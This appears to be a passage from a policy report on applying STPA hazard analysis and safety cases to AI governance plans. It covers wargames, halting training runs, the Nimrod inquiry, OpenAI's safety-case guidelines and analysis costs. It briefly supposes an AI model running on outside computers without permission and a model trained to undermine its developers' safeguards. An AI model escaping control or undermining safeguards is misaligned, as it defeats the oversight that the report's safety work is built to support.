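The most interesting result for MAIM comes from two games that the MIRI essay mentions briefly, Superintelligence Rising (presumably Intelligence Rising) and AI 2027. Players representing the United States and China commonly sabotaged each other's AI projects in secret, which slowed both sides. The essay's author had not yet seen a session in which espionage, cyberattacks or even physical strikes halted AI development, but warns that the sample is limited.

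Hendrycks and his co-authors expected the threat of sabotage to discourage the attempt, while the RAND critics feared a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". In the exercise, the players instead came to accept sabotage as routine. An STPA of the plan would probably list sabotage that has no effect, but only as one entry among many, with nothing to suggest that the two sides would settle into this pattern.

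The result may also come from the rules of the exercise. Its designers had to decide how many months a cyberattack delays the victim, and a longer delay might have stopped a project for good. Players also know that nobody will die, so they may order an attack more readily than a real president would.

Scenario exercises can also time decisions. The analysis of the accord had to leave blank the number of hours allowed for halting a training run. An exercise with a real company's staff could show how long they take to reach the person who can stop the run, even if it couldn't show how much damage a model would do in the meantime. It could also reveal confusion over authority, for example where the accord's duties on repairs overlap. If one person plays the internal team and another the board committee, the organisers can see whether each waits for the other, whether they give contradictory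 orders, or whether they settle the matter with a phone call.

### What play leaves to chance

Each scenario session follows a single path. If the players in a mock Principals Committee decide in the first hour to shut down a data centre, nobody learns what would have happened if they had left it running. If a weakness has a 10 per cent chance of coming to light in any one session, the chance of it appearing at least once is 19 per cent in two sessions, 34 per cent in four and 99 per cent in 43. This assumes that the sessions are independent and that somebody notices the weakness and writes it down. A hazard analyst who fills in a grid has to consider the unlikely branch as well as the likely one, though possibly only briefly.

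The choice of opening event matters just as much. RAND's exercises begin with a crisis, so they are poorly suited to revealing the slow loosening of safeguards that Carlucci and colleagues described. An exercise about a rogue model will also reveal little about an auditor whose contract has lapsed, unless the organisers include one. Organisers could choose opening events from an STPA's list of unsafe control actions, picking those where the analysts were least sure what people would do.

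## Is the written record useful even when it contains nothing new?

The written record of an STPA can be useful even if critics had already raised every worry in it. Exercise organisers can borrow opening events from an STPA only because the analysts wrote down the whole list. People who took no part in the analysis can check how the analysts reached each finding, and the company can revise the analysis when its plan changes. But the record helps only if people read it and can act on it. In 2006 a British military aircraft exploded after a long safety document had reassured the people in charge of the aircraft.

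### What an auditor can check

A nuclear operator in the UK must have an adequate safety case, a written argument, backed by evidence, that its work is acceptably safe. In *The Purpose, Scope, and Content of Safety Cases* (2022), the Office for Nuclear Regulation tells its inspectors to expect a trail "from safety claims through arguments to evidence". Inspectors also look for a record of every operating limit on which the argument depends, so that they can trace each limit to the plant itself. In its guidance, the UK Ministry of Defence (2007) similarly expected safety cases to preserve important information "in a traceable way".

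STPA's labels create such a trail as analysts work. Mylius notes the relevant hazards beside each unsafe control action to provide this trail and to help decide which ones to deal with first.

The analysis of the White House accord can serve as an example. Suppose a company has completed it for its own use and settled the missing number of hours at 24. Part of the record might look like this:

| Label | Entry | Linked to |
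|---|---|---|
| L2 | Outside organisations lose data, money or the use of their computers | |
| H2 | The company's model operates on outside computers without permission | L2 |
| U3 | The training director halts the run days after the first alert | H2 |
| U5 | The training director halts the run too early. No hazard, because lost revenue is not on the list of losses | |
| R3 | The training director halts the run within 24 hours of the first alert | U3 |
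| E3 | Log of alerts and halts, kept by the head of monitoring | R3 |

Suppose the log shows that one run continued for 60 hours after an alert. An auditor can follow the labels from E3 through R3 and U3 to H2 and L2, and tell the board which rule the company broke, who was responsible, and what harm the rule is meant to prevent. The auditor can also start from the losses and check that every hazard leads to at least one requirement, and that every requirement has an owner and some evidence. If R3 had no log, the company couldn't show that anyone follows the rule.

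U5 records something the analysts considered and set aside, and why, so the auditor can ask for a new answer if that reason no longer holds.

The labels also help when the plan changes. If the company lets software halt a run whenever nobody acknowledges an alert in time, the analysts can search for "training director" to find the entries they need to redo (U3, U5 and R3), then ask the same four questions about the software.

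An auditor can check much less in an essay. Someone auditing Sanger's article on the accord can check whether the incidents he cites took place, but cannot tell whether he never thought about who should warn the owner of a hacked computer, or thought about it and was satisfied. The findings in IST's brief summaries of its exercises are no easier to trace. Critics could number their points and list what they examined, and organisers could publish transcripts, so hazard analysis is only one way of making people write down every step.

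None of these checks shows that the analysis is right. Twenty-four hours may be far too long, for example, and the labels would still match.

### The Nimrod safety case

Nimrod XV230, a Royal Air Force reconnaissance aircraft, caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan on 2 September 2006, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave, the barrister who led the inquiry, concluded in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that fuel had probably overflowed during air-to-air refuelling and met a very hot pipe. The fire broke out in an area that the crew could not reach and that had no automatic fire suppression. Design flaws dating from about 1969, 1979 and 1989 had created the danger.

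UK regulations had required safety cases for military aircraft since 2002. BAE Systems, the manufacturer, carried out the first two phases of the Nimrod's safety case, and the ministry's project team carried out the third. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, acted as independent adviser. Haddon Cave writes in the executive summary of *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230* that proper care in this work would have prevented the loss of the aircraft.

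Haddon-Cave says the Nimrod safety case missed the key dangers, yet it did list the fatal one, a fire caused by the hot pipe, as Hazard H73. BAE Systems had left 40 per cent of the hazards "Open" and 30 per cent "Unclassified", and H73 was both. The company did not disclose the extent of the unfinished work at the handover meetings in 2004. The project team failed to read the reports carefully, and QinetiQ signed off the work without reading any of them. The project team later rated H73 as "Tolerable". In November 2004, a pipe of the same kind had burst on another Nimrod, which he thinks should have been a "wake up call".

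The record was traceable, and anyone who counted the open entries would have seen that the work was unfinished. The people who signed it off apparently never counted them. The record did not prevent the fire, but after the crash it let the inquiry follow H73 from one organisation to the next and establish who had failed to deal with it.

### Why the documents gave comfort

Many of the people involved assumed that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for 30 years, so the safety case became a matter of ticking boxes. The format made this easier, because people writing a safety case usually start from the claim that a system is safe and then collect support for it. In *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, a speech to nuclear engineers, Haddon-Cave (2017) warns that such documents tend to become self-fulfilling prophecies. He is also wary of drawing the argument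 as a large diagram, because people find complexity comforting.

The document's length probably contributed as well. Haddon-Cave found that military safety cases were often made long to justify the consultants' invoices, and that they gave trivial hazards as much attention as catastrophic ones. A manager faced with a thick file may assume that it covers the important dangers and that somebody has dealt with them. The engineers at RAF Kinloss, where the Nimrods were based, could have corrected that assumption, but none of them took part in the safety case and very few knew it existed.

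The signatures added to the impression because each organisation could point to another that had supposedly checked the work. Similarly, each of the two checks in the White House accord can seem to excuse neglect of the other.

STPA avoids one of these problems, because its analysts start from losses and look for ways they could happen, so they don't have to defend a claim that the system is safe. The record can still be too long, though. Carlucci and colleagues got 250 scenarios from a language model. Mylius welcomes language models doing more of the analysis because this would relieve human experts, but it would also let people produce long records with almost no effort.

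Lord Cullen's inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove rail crash had heard similar complaints years earlier. A former railway inspector told him that auditors chased paper trails when they should have been checking what was happening on the ground, and that they seldom asked whether the safety case itself was adequate. The accord's auditors could easily fall into the same habit, because their task is to check that controls operate "as intended".

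*Safety work versus the safety of work* (Rae and Provan, 2019) separates the activities people carry out in the name of safety from the prevention of harm. An organisation can do many of these activities without knowing whether they prevent harm. The sociologist Lee Clarke argues in *Mission Improbable* (1999) that organisations write plans for disasters nobody knows how to control, such as an enormous oil spill, partly to persuade the public that they are in control. He calls these plans "fantasy documents". A plan for regaining control of an AI model resembles Clarke's examples more than the Nimrod case, because engineers understood burning fuel well but nobody has much experience of stopping a model that has escaped.

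Clarke's argument applies to any plan, with or without a worksheet. The worksheet may make the plan look more scientific, but it also gives a sceptical reader more to check.

### Keeping the record tied to decisions

Haddon-Cave called safety cases invaluable when people use them properly, and MOD guidance still treats them as good practice. He recommended keeping them but renaming them "Risk Cases", so that nobody would start by assuming safety. The armed forces and their regulator would write them without outsourcing the work to industry. The people who fly and maintain the aircraft would have a major role, and the documents would be short and easy to understand.

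Lord Cullen's inquiry suggests how to keep documents short and still give an auditor the full grid of answers. He thought a safety case could state which methods the analysts had used and where to find the details. An AI company's board committee could then read two pages on the worst open hazards, while the auditor works through the grid.

Haddon-Cave also shared the view of John McDermid and Tim Kelly, two safety specialists at the University of York, that a safety case should support particular decisions, such as whether to accept a risk or spend money on reducing it. A company could rule, for example, that no training run may start while a hazard that could kill people remains open. A similar rule would have stopped the Nimrod handover if anyone had enforced it. But it would also have given the project team a reason to reclassify H73 as "Tolerable", which the team did even without such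 a rule. Someone independent therefore needs to read the company's reasons each time it closes a hazard. Kelly lists as a common trap that organisations find people to write safety cases but too often lack people with the skill to challenge them.

Some defenders of safety cases think critics make too much of the Nimrod. In *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper*, Wilkinson objects that Leveson, another critic, gave this one failure far more space than she gave to researchers who have pointed out benefits. The objection seems fair, since a safety case that works does not lead to a public inquiry. But Wilkinson agrees with her that there is no rigorous evidence for judging how well safety cases work. Major accidents are rare, and a document's influence is hard to separate from everything else.

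Another paper, *Safety Cases*, suggests looking at the intermediate steps by which a safety case meets or fails to meet its purpose. For an AI company, the most informative step is probably whether the analysis changed a decision. Researchers could count the training runs a company delayed or altered because of an entry in the record. If the count stays at zero for several years, the company probably keeps the record for appearances.

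### Who asks for structured analysis

Governments, standards bodies and companies now ask for structured analysis of AI risks, but mostly let the AI developer choose the method.

According to Touzet and colleagues, the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which companies sign voluntarily to help show that they comply with the EU AI Act, explicitly calls on them to model systemic risks. California's SB 53 specifies what developers must publish and report, but not how to look for hazards. ISO 31000, the international risk management standard, is more general. Mylius cites it in support of STPA because it calls on organisations to identify, analyse and evaluate risks systematically. Touzet and colleagues consider it less relevant to advanced AI because it defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on an organisation's objectives, while the dangers of AI extend to people outside the organisation.

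The table compares these demands with the White House accord, OpenAI's recent guidelines, and nuclear regulation in the UK.

| Source | Force | What it asks for | How far it prescribes a method |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Voluntary, but supports compliance with a law | Modelling of systemic risks | No particular procedure |
| California's SB 53 | Law | A published safety framework, and reports on internal use and incidents | Topics to cover |
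| ISO 31000 | Voluntary | Systematic identification, analysis and evaluation of risks | General principles |
| White House accord | Voluntary | Four layers of control | None |
| OpenAI's guidelines of September 2026 | The company's own | A written safety argument before a major training run continues | Topics to cover, and steps for reviewing the argument |
| UK nuclear regulation | Law and licence conditions | A safety case with thorough and systematic identification of hazards | Expected content, but no set format |

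Even the nuclear regulator leaves the format to the operator. The main difference from SB 53 is that the regulator's inspectors assess the safety case, and the operator is expected to have a satisfactory one before moving on to stages such as construction or operation. An AI company could write an equally good document under SB 53, but nobody would have to approve it before training continued.

One document may also serve several of these demands. OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* in May 2026 to cover both California's law and the EU rules. OpenAI (2026) says the document explains how the company's practices align with legal requirements, and that its Preparedness Framework remains the foundation. This is a sensible way to avoid duplication, but it is also the sort of document that Lord Cullen's witnesses worried about, because it exists mainly to show compliance.

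The demands may become stricter. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) says OpenAI is asking for mandatory national safety requirements based on what models can do, and supports state laws until Congress acts. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic also plan to set up a standards body by early 2027, according to the blogger thezvi in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. Such a body could choose a common method, which no individual company has much reason to do.

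### OpenAI's safety cases for training

OpenAI's proposal is the most detailed of the voluntary ones, and it applies earlier than usual. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as an argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context, but OpenAI wants one while the model is still in training. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, states that companies should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any major run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its results. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and doubts that they can yet be as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power.

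*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese-language news report by 卜, describes how OpenAI plans to review these arguments. Several of the steps address faults that Haddon-Cave found in the Nimrod safety case.

| Fault in the Nimrod safety case | Step in OpenAI's guidelines | Remaining weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Hardly anyone challenged the argument | Someone outside the run's team writes a dissent, and the team has to respond | The dissenter works for the same company |
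| The project team signed off unfinished work | Senior reviewers, including the heads of research and safety and the chief scientist, can each veto the run | All of them may want the model finished |
| The independent adviser signed without reading the reports | Auditors get enough access to verify the argument | Access does not make anyone read |
| A burst pipe in 2004 did not prompt a rethink | A new problem that could invalidate the argument triggers a plan to pause all the runs concerned | Somebody has to recognise that the problem matters |

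The guidelines also fill some of the gaps in the accord. They explicitly authorize several people to stop a run, and they require runs to pause automatically if nobody responds to a high-priority alert in time. OpenAI promises to notify affected outsiders as soon as possible.

However, the guidelines do not ask for a hazard analysis. The technical argument must cover how the company trains the model to behave, contains it, and monitors it. This works as a checklist of safeguards, and a danger outside these topics may never be recorded. Touzet and colleagues make a similar point about AI safety cases in general. They think companies should first build scenarios that lead from hazards to harm and then use them in the safety case, because a safety case cannot replace that work.

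In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reported that the company had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model moved to the next stage. It is less clear how much the safety cases influenced the restart of training after the September pause. Singh reports in *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* that reinforcement learning resumed on 1 October, three days after OpenAI published the guidelines. Singh credits additional safeguards and does not mention a safety case.

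David Robinson, who wrote the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, doubts that new rules will be enough. He resigned and argued in an essay on 3 October that the company's rush from one launch to the next leaves too little room for care. *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits*, in The News International, attributes the problem to the company's culture rather than a missing rule. OpenAI says it keeps strengthening its safety practices. Robinson's complaint resembles Haddon-Cave's account of the Ministry of Defence, where years of cuts and reorganisation distracted people from safety while the Nimrod paperwork continued. OpenAI has tried to respond to such pressures by including safety in the performance reviews of the leaders in charge of training, though those leaders will presumably also want to finish on time.

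Outside reviewers may offer better protection, provided they examine the systems as well as the documents. The AI safety groups METR and Redwood Research reported on 22 October that they had found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal system, three weeks after training had resumed with the additional safeguards, so the company's own checks had evidently not been enough.

OpenAI then signed agreements with four outside groups, METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, for assessments that complement its safety cases. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi calls them credible partners but says the arrangement falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. OpenAI presents the arrangement as part of its commitments under the White House accord.

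Apollo's task is much like the auditor's in the example. A team of six will spend four months testing four claims, one of which is that training did not give the model incentives to undermine its developers' safeguards. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, including evidence behind a conclusion, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how any removal affects its conclusions, and will list the questions it could not assess. Readers may therefore be unable to trace every conclusion back to its evidence, but they will know roughly where the gaps are.

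## What does hazard analysis cost, and when is it worth doing?

A small hazard analysis can take less than one person's working week. Google engineers have reported one that used about 27 hours of staff time and another that used about 50, though these figures leave out staff training and both analyses covered only part of the system. Apollo's assessment for OpenAI would take roughly 4,000 hours if all six people worked on it full-time for four months, but they will be testing a model's training and not just reading a plan. Even a small analysis wastes time if it finds nothing that other reviewers would have missed, or if nobody fixes what it finds.

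### Google's pilot

To show that STPA is affordable, Mylius cites a pilot at Google in which two engineers worked part-time for five months on the reliability of the company's services. He quotes the claim that doing the analysis up front "would likely have prevented at least 4 major incidents". That claim comes from a 2021 Google document by Tim Falzone, an engineer there, and John Thomas, who is one of STPA's main developers and wrote its handbook with Leveson.

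The wording varies: elsewhere in the same paper, the quotation refers to four "other" major incidents, which may mean that the engineers started from an incident they already knew about. In a talk, *STPA & AI Control* (2025), Mylius said only that Google thinks the results could have prevented four serious incidents. All these judgements were made in hindsight, and their value depends on whether the engineers had read about the incidents before they started.

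The time the two engineers spent on the pilot is also unclear. They spent about 350 hours if "part-time" meant one day a week, or about 870 if it meant half their time.

Google's later account, *The Evolution of SRE at Google* (Falzone and Treynor Sloss, 2024), doesn't mention the pilot. It puts the effort at "engineer-weeks of work per analysis" and reports that Google has found hundreds of scenarios with STPA. Its main example is a 2021 outage, in which a program that trims the computing resources allotted to each service received a false reading and scheduled a drastic cut to a critical service. The cut was set to take effect several weeks later so that somebody could object, but nobody received a notice, and the service went down. A safety framework could easily contain the same flaw if changes to it take effect after a review period unless someone objects. The example shows that STPA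 can explain an outage well. It is weaker evidence that STPA would have found the flaw beforehand, though Falzone and Treynor Sloss say it has done so in other systems.

### Two smaller analyses

The 27-hour analysis concerned software that reads an outside supplier's list of road closures and updates Google Maps. The design looked simple, and its reviewers had approved it. Theo Klein, a Google engineer, then asked the developers for an hour and a half to try STPA. They found three gaps and asked for more time, and five engineers eventually found seven design flaws, as Klein explains in Google's podcast episode *The One with STPA, Jeffrey Snover, and Theo Klein*. The 27 hours include the repairs, which only required rewriting the design document because the software had not been built yet.

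One flaw was that the software compared each new list with the previous one and acted only on the differences. If it failed to add a closure to the map, the next comparison showed nothing new, so it never tried again. A board committee could have the same problem if its reports cover only what has changed since the last meeting, because unresolved issues would drop out.

Klein, Holthaus and Barroso (2025), in *STPA for Software Systems*, give the total as 26 hours and estimate that fixing the flaws after launch would have taken months. Klein (2025), in *Mapping a Better Future with STPA*, also says that his team has prevented major incidents. These savings are plausible, but they are estimates of what would have happened without the analysis. It is also unclear how much of the credit belongs to STPA, because nobody asked the ordinary reviewers, who had missed the flaws, to spend a similar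 number of extra hours looking.

The 50-hour analysis is more like analysing a governance plan because it concerned people and their duties. *STPA for program management* (Ram and Holthaus, 2025) describes a Google programme that selects training material on generative AI for the company's divisions. Two facilitators and the programme's owner met for about an hour a week for four months. They drew a control structure running from the company's leaders through the selection team to the product teams and a representative in each division. They used it to clarify responsibilities and look for missing ways to influence the programme.

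Ram and Holthaus mainly found that some divisions took little part and that the representatives needed more support, which an experienced manager might have said after a few conversations. They call their results accurate but "not exhaustive", and do not compare them with anyone else's.

Klein says in the podcast that his colleagues at Google tend to do about 20 per cent of an STPA, because by then they have found so much to fix. This is a sensible way to get new findings with less work, but it gives up completeness. Google's experience therefore does not show that the high level of certainty Mylius wants would take little work. Mylius suggests saving time by concentrating on the worst losses, but the analysts still need a detailed control structure before they can narrow their search.

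### Hospitals and policy reviews

The reported time that FMEA takes in hospitals varies widely. Habraken, van der Schaaf and colleagues (2009) studied thirteen analyses in Dutch health care, which took 69 person-hours on average, not counting the reports. Users complained that the method was very time-consuming. *Evaluation of failure modes and effect analysis for routine risk assessment* gives a range of 30 to 258 hours for published timings and notes that few papers include any. *Hazardous to your health*, an article for health managers, puts the average at 10 hours, including 4 to 8 hours of meetings. That may be the time each participant spends, in which case a team of seven would use about 70 hours, close to the Dutch average.

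Less formal methods can be faster. In the warfarin study by Potts and colleagues, the FMEA group listed 2.4 risks per person-hour and the guided brainstorming group listed 6.1. These rates exclude the facilitators' time and are not weighted by the importance of each risk.

The nearest figure for an expert review of a plan comes from Australia, where a group held a workshop to consider how a plan for carrying out a policy would affect health and whether it would treat some people unfairly. *A rapid equity focused health impact assessment of a policy implementation plan* reports that the review took 106 hours, including 42 for the workshop and 48 for writing the report. A company that budgets only for meetings may therefore underestimate the time by more than half. Fuller health impact assessments often take between 684 and 3,784 hours.

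The main expense of a scenario exercise is usually the players' time. Fifteen people playing for eight hours spend 120 hours in total, and somebody also has to write the scenario beforehand and the report afterwards.

The table converts several of these figures into money at an invented rate of $150 an hour.

| Work | Hours | Cost at $150 an hour | What the hours leave out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's road-closure software | 27 | About $4,000 | Training, and most of the control structure |
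| Google's training programme | About 50 | $7,500 | Training, and an exhaustive search |
| Dutch hospital FMEA, on average | 69 | About $10,000 | Writing the report |
| Australian policy review | 106 | About $16,000 | Travel and catering, about $350 |
| Google's 2021 pilot | 350 to 870, estimated | $53,000 to $131,000 | Unclear |

The cost ranges for hazard analysis and expert critique overlap so much that cost alone gives little reason to prefer either. The share of the plan that people examine seems to matter more than the method they use.

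### Hidden costs

Google has spent several years learning how to teach STPA. In *Teaching a new way to prevent outages at Google*, Holthaus describes a two-day workshop on control structures alone. Seven people brought seven different systems, and the instructors struggled to learn enough about each one. Google later offered a three-day workshop on the whole method. It filled up within days, but only about half of those who registered came, and most of them did not go on to analyse their own systems. Holthaus says beginners also need guidance from someone with experience.

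Training one person for three eight-hour days takes nearly as much time as the entire road-closure analysis. If one participant in ten later carries out an analysis (an invented rate), Google's training takes 240 hours of participants' time for each new analyst. A company that wants a single analysis would probably do better to hire a specialist. Mylius thinks someone who already works in system safety could learn STPA within a few weeks, but an AI company's policy staff may not have that background.

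Preparation for an FMEA can also take longer than the meetings. According to *Failure mode and effects analysis*, the facilitator at one community radiotherapy practice took a five-day course, then gave a one-hour seminar to about 30 staff, met each team member and held two classes for the team. If the course days lasted eight hours and the team had eight members, this preparation took roughly 100 person-hours.

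The analysts also need time with people who know how the institution works. The road-closure analysis probably went quickly because the developers took part and could explain how the software behaved. For a safety framework, the equivalent people are the head of security, the company's lawyers and whoever would have to halt a training run. These people are busy. Without their help, outside analysts can only mark a duty as "absent" and hope that someone inside corrects any mistakes.

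Minor entries take up time too. *A Case Study on Improving Intensive Care Unit (ICU) Services Reliability* reports that one unit's team listed 378 possible failures and judged 18 unacceptable, while another's listed 184 and judged 42 unacceptable. If the first team spent ten minutes on each entry, it spent 60 hours on failures it decided to accept. Some of this is unavoidable, since a team has to look at an entry to know whether it matters. But a team that lists everything may be tired by the time it reaches the important entries. *Proactive Risk Assessment through Failure Mode and Effect Analysis (FMEA)* treats this as a trade-off between completeness and practicality.

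Google saves time by ranking scenarios partly by how much they would cost to prevent, and engineers fix the cheap ones early. This works less well for governance. Naming someone for an unassigned duty takes almost no effort, while giving a safety committee the power to overrule the chief executive is very hard. A company that started with the easiest repairs could make dozens of them and never reach the most important weakness.

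### Help from language models

Language models can make an analysis much quicker to write, but somebody still has to check it. Mylius argues that STPA, like other systematic methods, suits them because it divides the work into small tasks and labels each result, so that people can trace and question it. His paper does not test this idea, and he acknowledges a more cautious view. Graydon and Lehman concluded in 2025 that people should treat the use of language models to help write safety arguments as experimental until further research proves it valid. Mylius expects newer models to become much more reliable.

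Carlucci and colleagues had a model write about 250 scenarios. A person checking them at five minutes each would need about 21 hours, which is most of the time that Google's engineers spent on the whole road-closure analysis.

Reading the list also does not reveal what the model left out. To check for omissions, a person can answer the questions for two or three directives before seeing the model's answers, and then compare the two sets. If the model missed several of the person's findings, someone will have to redo the rest of its work as well, and using the model will have saved little work. Asking a second model is a weaker check, because models trained on similar text may miss the same things.

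Models are probably most useful for gap analysis. A model can list every duty in a long safety framework and who has it, and a person can check each row against the text in seconds. But if the model lists no owner for a duty, only someone who knows the company can say whether that's true in practice.

### A break-even rule

Let p be the chance that the analysis finds a correctable weakness that other reviewers would miss. Let a be the chance that somebody then acts on it, L the loss that this avoids, and C the full cost of the analysis, including training and checking. The analysis pays if

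p × a × L > C.

L has to be an average because most weaknesses never cause harm. If a weakness has a 1 per cent chance of leading to a $50 million loss, removing it is worth $500,000.

The numbers in this example are invented. A company considers a 200-hour analysis at $150 an hour, so C is $30,000. It estimates p at 20 per cent, a at 50 per cent and L at $500,000. The expected benefit is 0.2 × 0.5 × $500,000 = $50,000, which is more than the analysis costs. If managers were busier and a fell to 20 per cent, the expected benefit would be only $20,000, which is less than the analysis costs. The break-even value of a is 30 per cent.

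Now suppose that a gap analysis takes up 10 of the 200 hours and accounts for half of the chance of finding the weakness.

| Part of the work | Cost | Chance of finding the weakness | Expected benefit | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gap analysis, 10 hours | $1,500 | 10% | $25,000 | +$23,500 |
| All later steps, 190 hours | $28,500 | 10% | $25,000 | −$3,500 |
| Whole analysis, 200 hours | $30,000 | 20% | $50,000 | +$20,000 |

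The whole analysis is worth doing, but the company would do better to stop after the gap analysis. An early success can make the complete procedure look worthwhile when most of its value came from the first morning, so companies should apply the rule again before each new stage.

The value of p depends on what the other reviewers would have found. If the company would otherwise spend the $30,000 on 200 more hours of expert reading, it should count only the weaknesses that those experts would also miss. The software inspection experiments suggest that p could then be considerably smaller, especially if the experts divided the topics among themselves.

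The value of L depends on whose losses are counted. If nine-tenths of the $50 million loss falls on outsiders, the company's own L is $50,000 and the analysis is worth only $5,000 to it. A regulator that counts everyone's losses would still want the analysis done. This is a good argument for requiring some form of hazard analysis by law, as long as the analysis finds enough to justify its cost.

The rule is less helpful for catastrophes. If a weakness could contribute to a disaster whose losses are valued at trillions of dollars, even a tiny chance of finding it justifies almost any analysis, but it also justifies another month of expert reading, another exercise and another audit. A company with a limited budget has to choose the one that would find the most for the same money, and it cannot use the rule to do that without evidence about p.

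### Mylius's proposed pilot

A trial inside an AI company could supply some of that evidence. Mylius recommends that a company without a structured method give one or two people a single threat model, which describes one way its AI could cause serious harm. After any training they need, they would interview people who know the system and carry out an STPA. The company would compare the results with the dangers its current methods had already identified, develop safeguards against the new ones, and repeat the STPA to see whether the safeguards work. It would then weigh the hours spent against the number of new scenarios and the severity of the losses.

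The timesheets would give a reasonable estimate of C, and the new scenarios would give a first idea of p. However, the STPA team would have extra hours and fresh interviews, so some of its "new" scenarios might be worries that staff had never written down. The company could test this by giving another pair of people the same interviews and hours but no procedure. It should also check six months later how many of the recommended safeguards are in place, to estimate a.

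A single trial gives little information about p, because it either finds a serious new weakness or it doesn't. Even if a company ran five trials and two succeeded, the 95 per cent interval for the success rate would run from about 12 to 77 per cent. Companies could learn more by pooling their results. Mylius suggests that they work with an independent organisation such as the Frontier Model Forum to agree on terms, system boundaries and common control actions. Companies could then adapt parts of an existing analysis, which would also lower their costs.

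### Which plans justify the effort

Hazard analysis is most likely to be worth doing when a plan identifies the parties and their duties. The analyst can then draw the control structure from the text, and the problems they find will be specific enough to fix. OpenAI's September guidelines, which specify who may veto a training run, are a better candidate than the proposal for mutual sabotage, which leaves almost everything to "states".

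Shared responsibilities, such as the accord's overlapping duties on repairs, raise the chance that hazard analysis will find something new. In another example, from Klein and colleagues, developers and reliability engineers share the duty of responding to alerts, and each group expects the other to respond. A critic may count the two teams as two safeguards and miss this problem.

Hazard analysis is more valuable when a decision is hard to reverse, because a mistake can do more damage. A company can restart a training run the day after halting it by mistake, but it cannot take back a dangerous model that it has published for anyone to download. Analysing the procedure for a quarterly report beforehand is less valuable, because the company can correct the procedure after the first failure.

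Outside scrutiny makes it more likely that someone will act on a hazard analysis. An auditor or regulator can ask why a weakness hasn't been fixed, and can use the written record even if it contains no new findings. An analysis that nobody with authority asked for may have no effect, however good it is.

A rough sketch of a plan is usually a poor subject for hazard analysis, because the analyst has to invent much of the control structure and the next draft may make the work obsolete. The exception is when the people writing the plan do the analysis themselves. Klein says in the podcast that Google has begun to use STPA to design systems that do not yet exist. The drafters of a safety framework could similarly decide who can halt a run before they write the rest, when changing the answer takes a few minutes.

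If experts disagree about a plan's basic premise, they should settle that before anyone starts a hazard analysis. Otherwise, an analyst could spend weeks working out who should call off an attack on a rival's data centre, only for the government to conclude that it should never threaten such an attack.

A deadline of a few days rules out most hazard analysis work. The companies in the White House accord had four weeks to form their internal teams and hire auditors. At the pace of Google's training programme, analysts would have met four times in that period. The companies would easily have had time for a gap analysis, and for a 90-minute session like the one on road closures if someone experienced could lead it.

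### A cheap order of work

The following order puts the quickest steps early, so a company can stop when further work no longer seems worthwhile. The times are rough guesses for a short plan.

1. Three people who know the subject spend an hour on whether the plan's aim and main assumptions make sense. If they reject the premise, the company stops there.
2. One analyst spends four hours on a gap analysis and sends the blank entries to someone inside the institution, who may be able to fill many of them by email.
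3. Two people spend two hours drawing a small control structure and checking that every controller receives the feedback it needs. Holthaus says that a typical structure at Google has 10 to 15 boxes, and that one with only four revealed missing feedback immediately.
4. Five people, including those who would carry out the orders, spend 90 minutes on the directive whose failure would be hardest to reverse. They ask STPA's four questions about it and discuss how each unsafe control action could come about.

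This comes to about 19 hours, or $2,800 at the invented rate. If the last session reveals a real weakness that nobody had noticed, the group can hold another on the next most important directive. If it produces only familiar worries, the group may have picked the wrong directive and should probably try one more before giving up. A fault tree is worth adding if the plan relies on several safeguards that back each other up, because they may share a cause of failure.

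The group should also list the directives it did not examine. Otherwise a board member may mistake 19 hours of work for a complete analysis, much as the people responsible for the Nimrod were reassured by an unfinished safety case.
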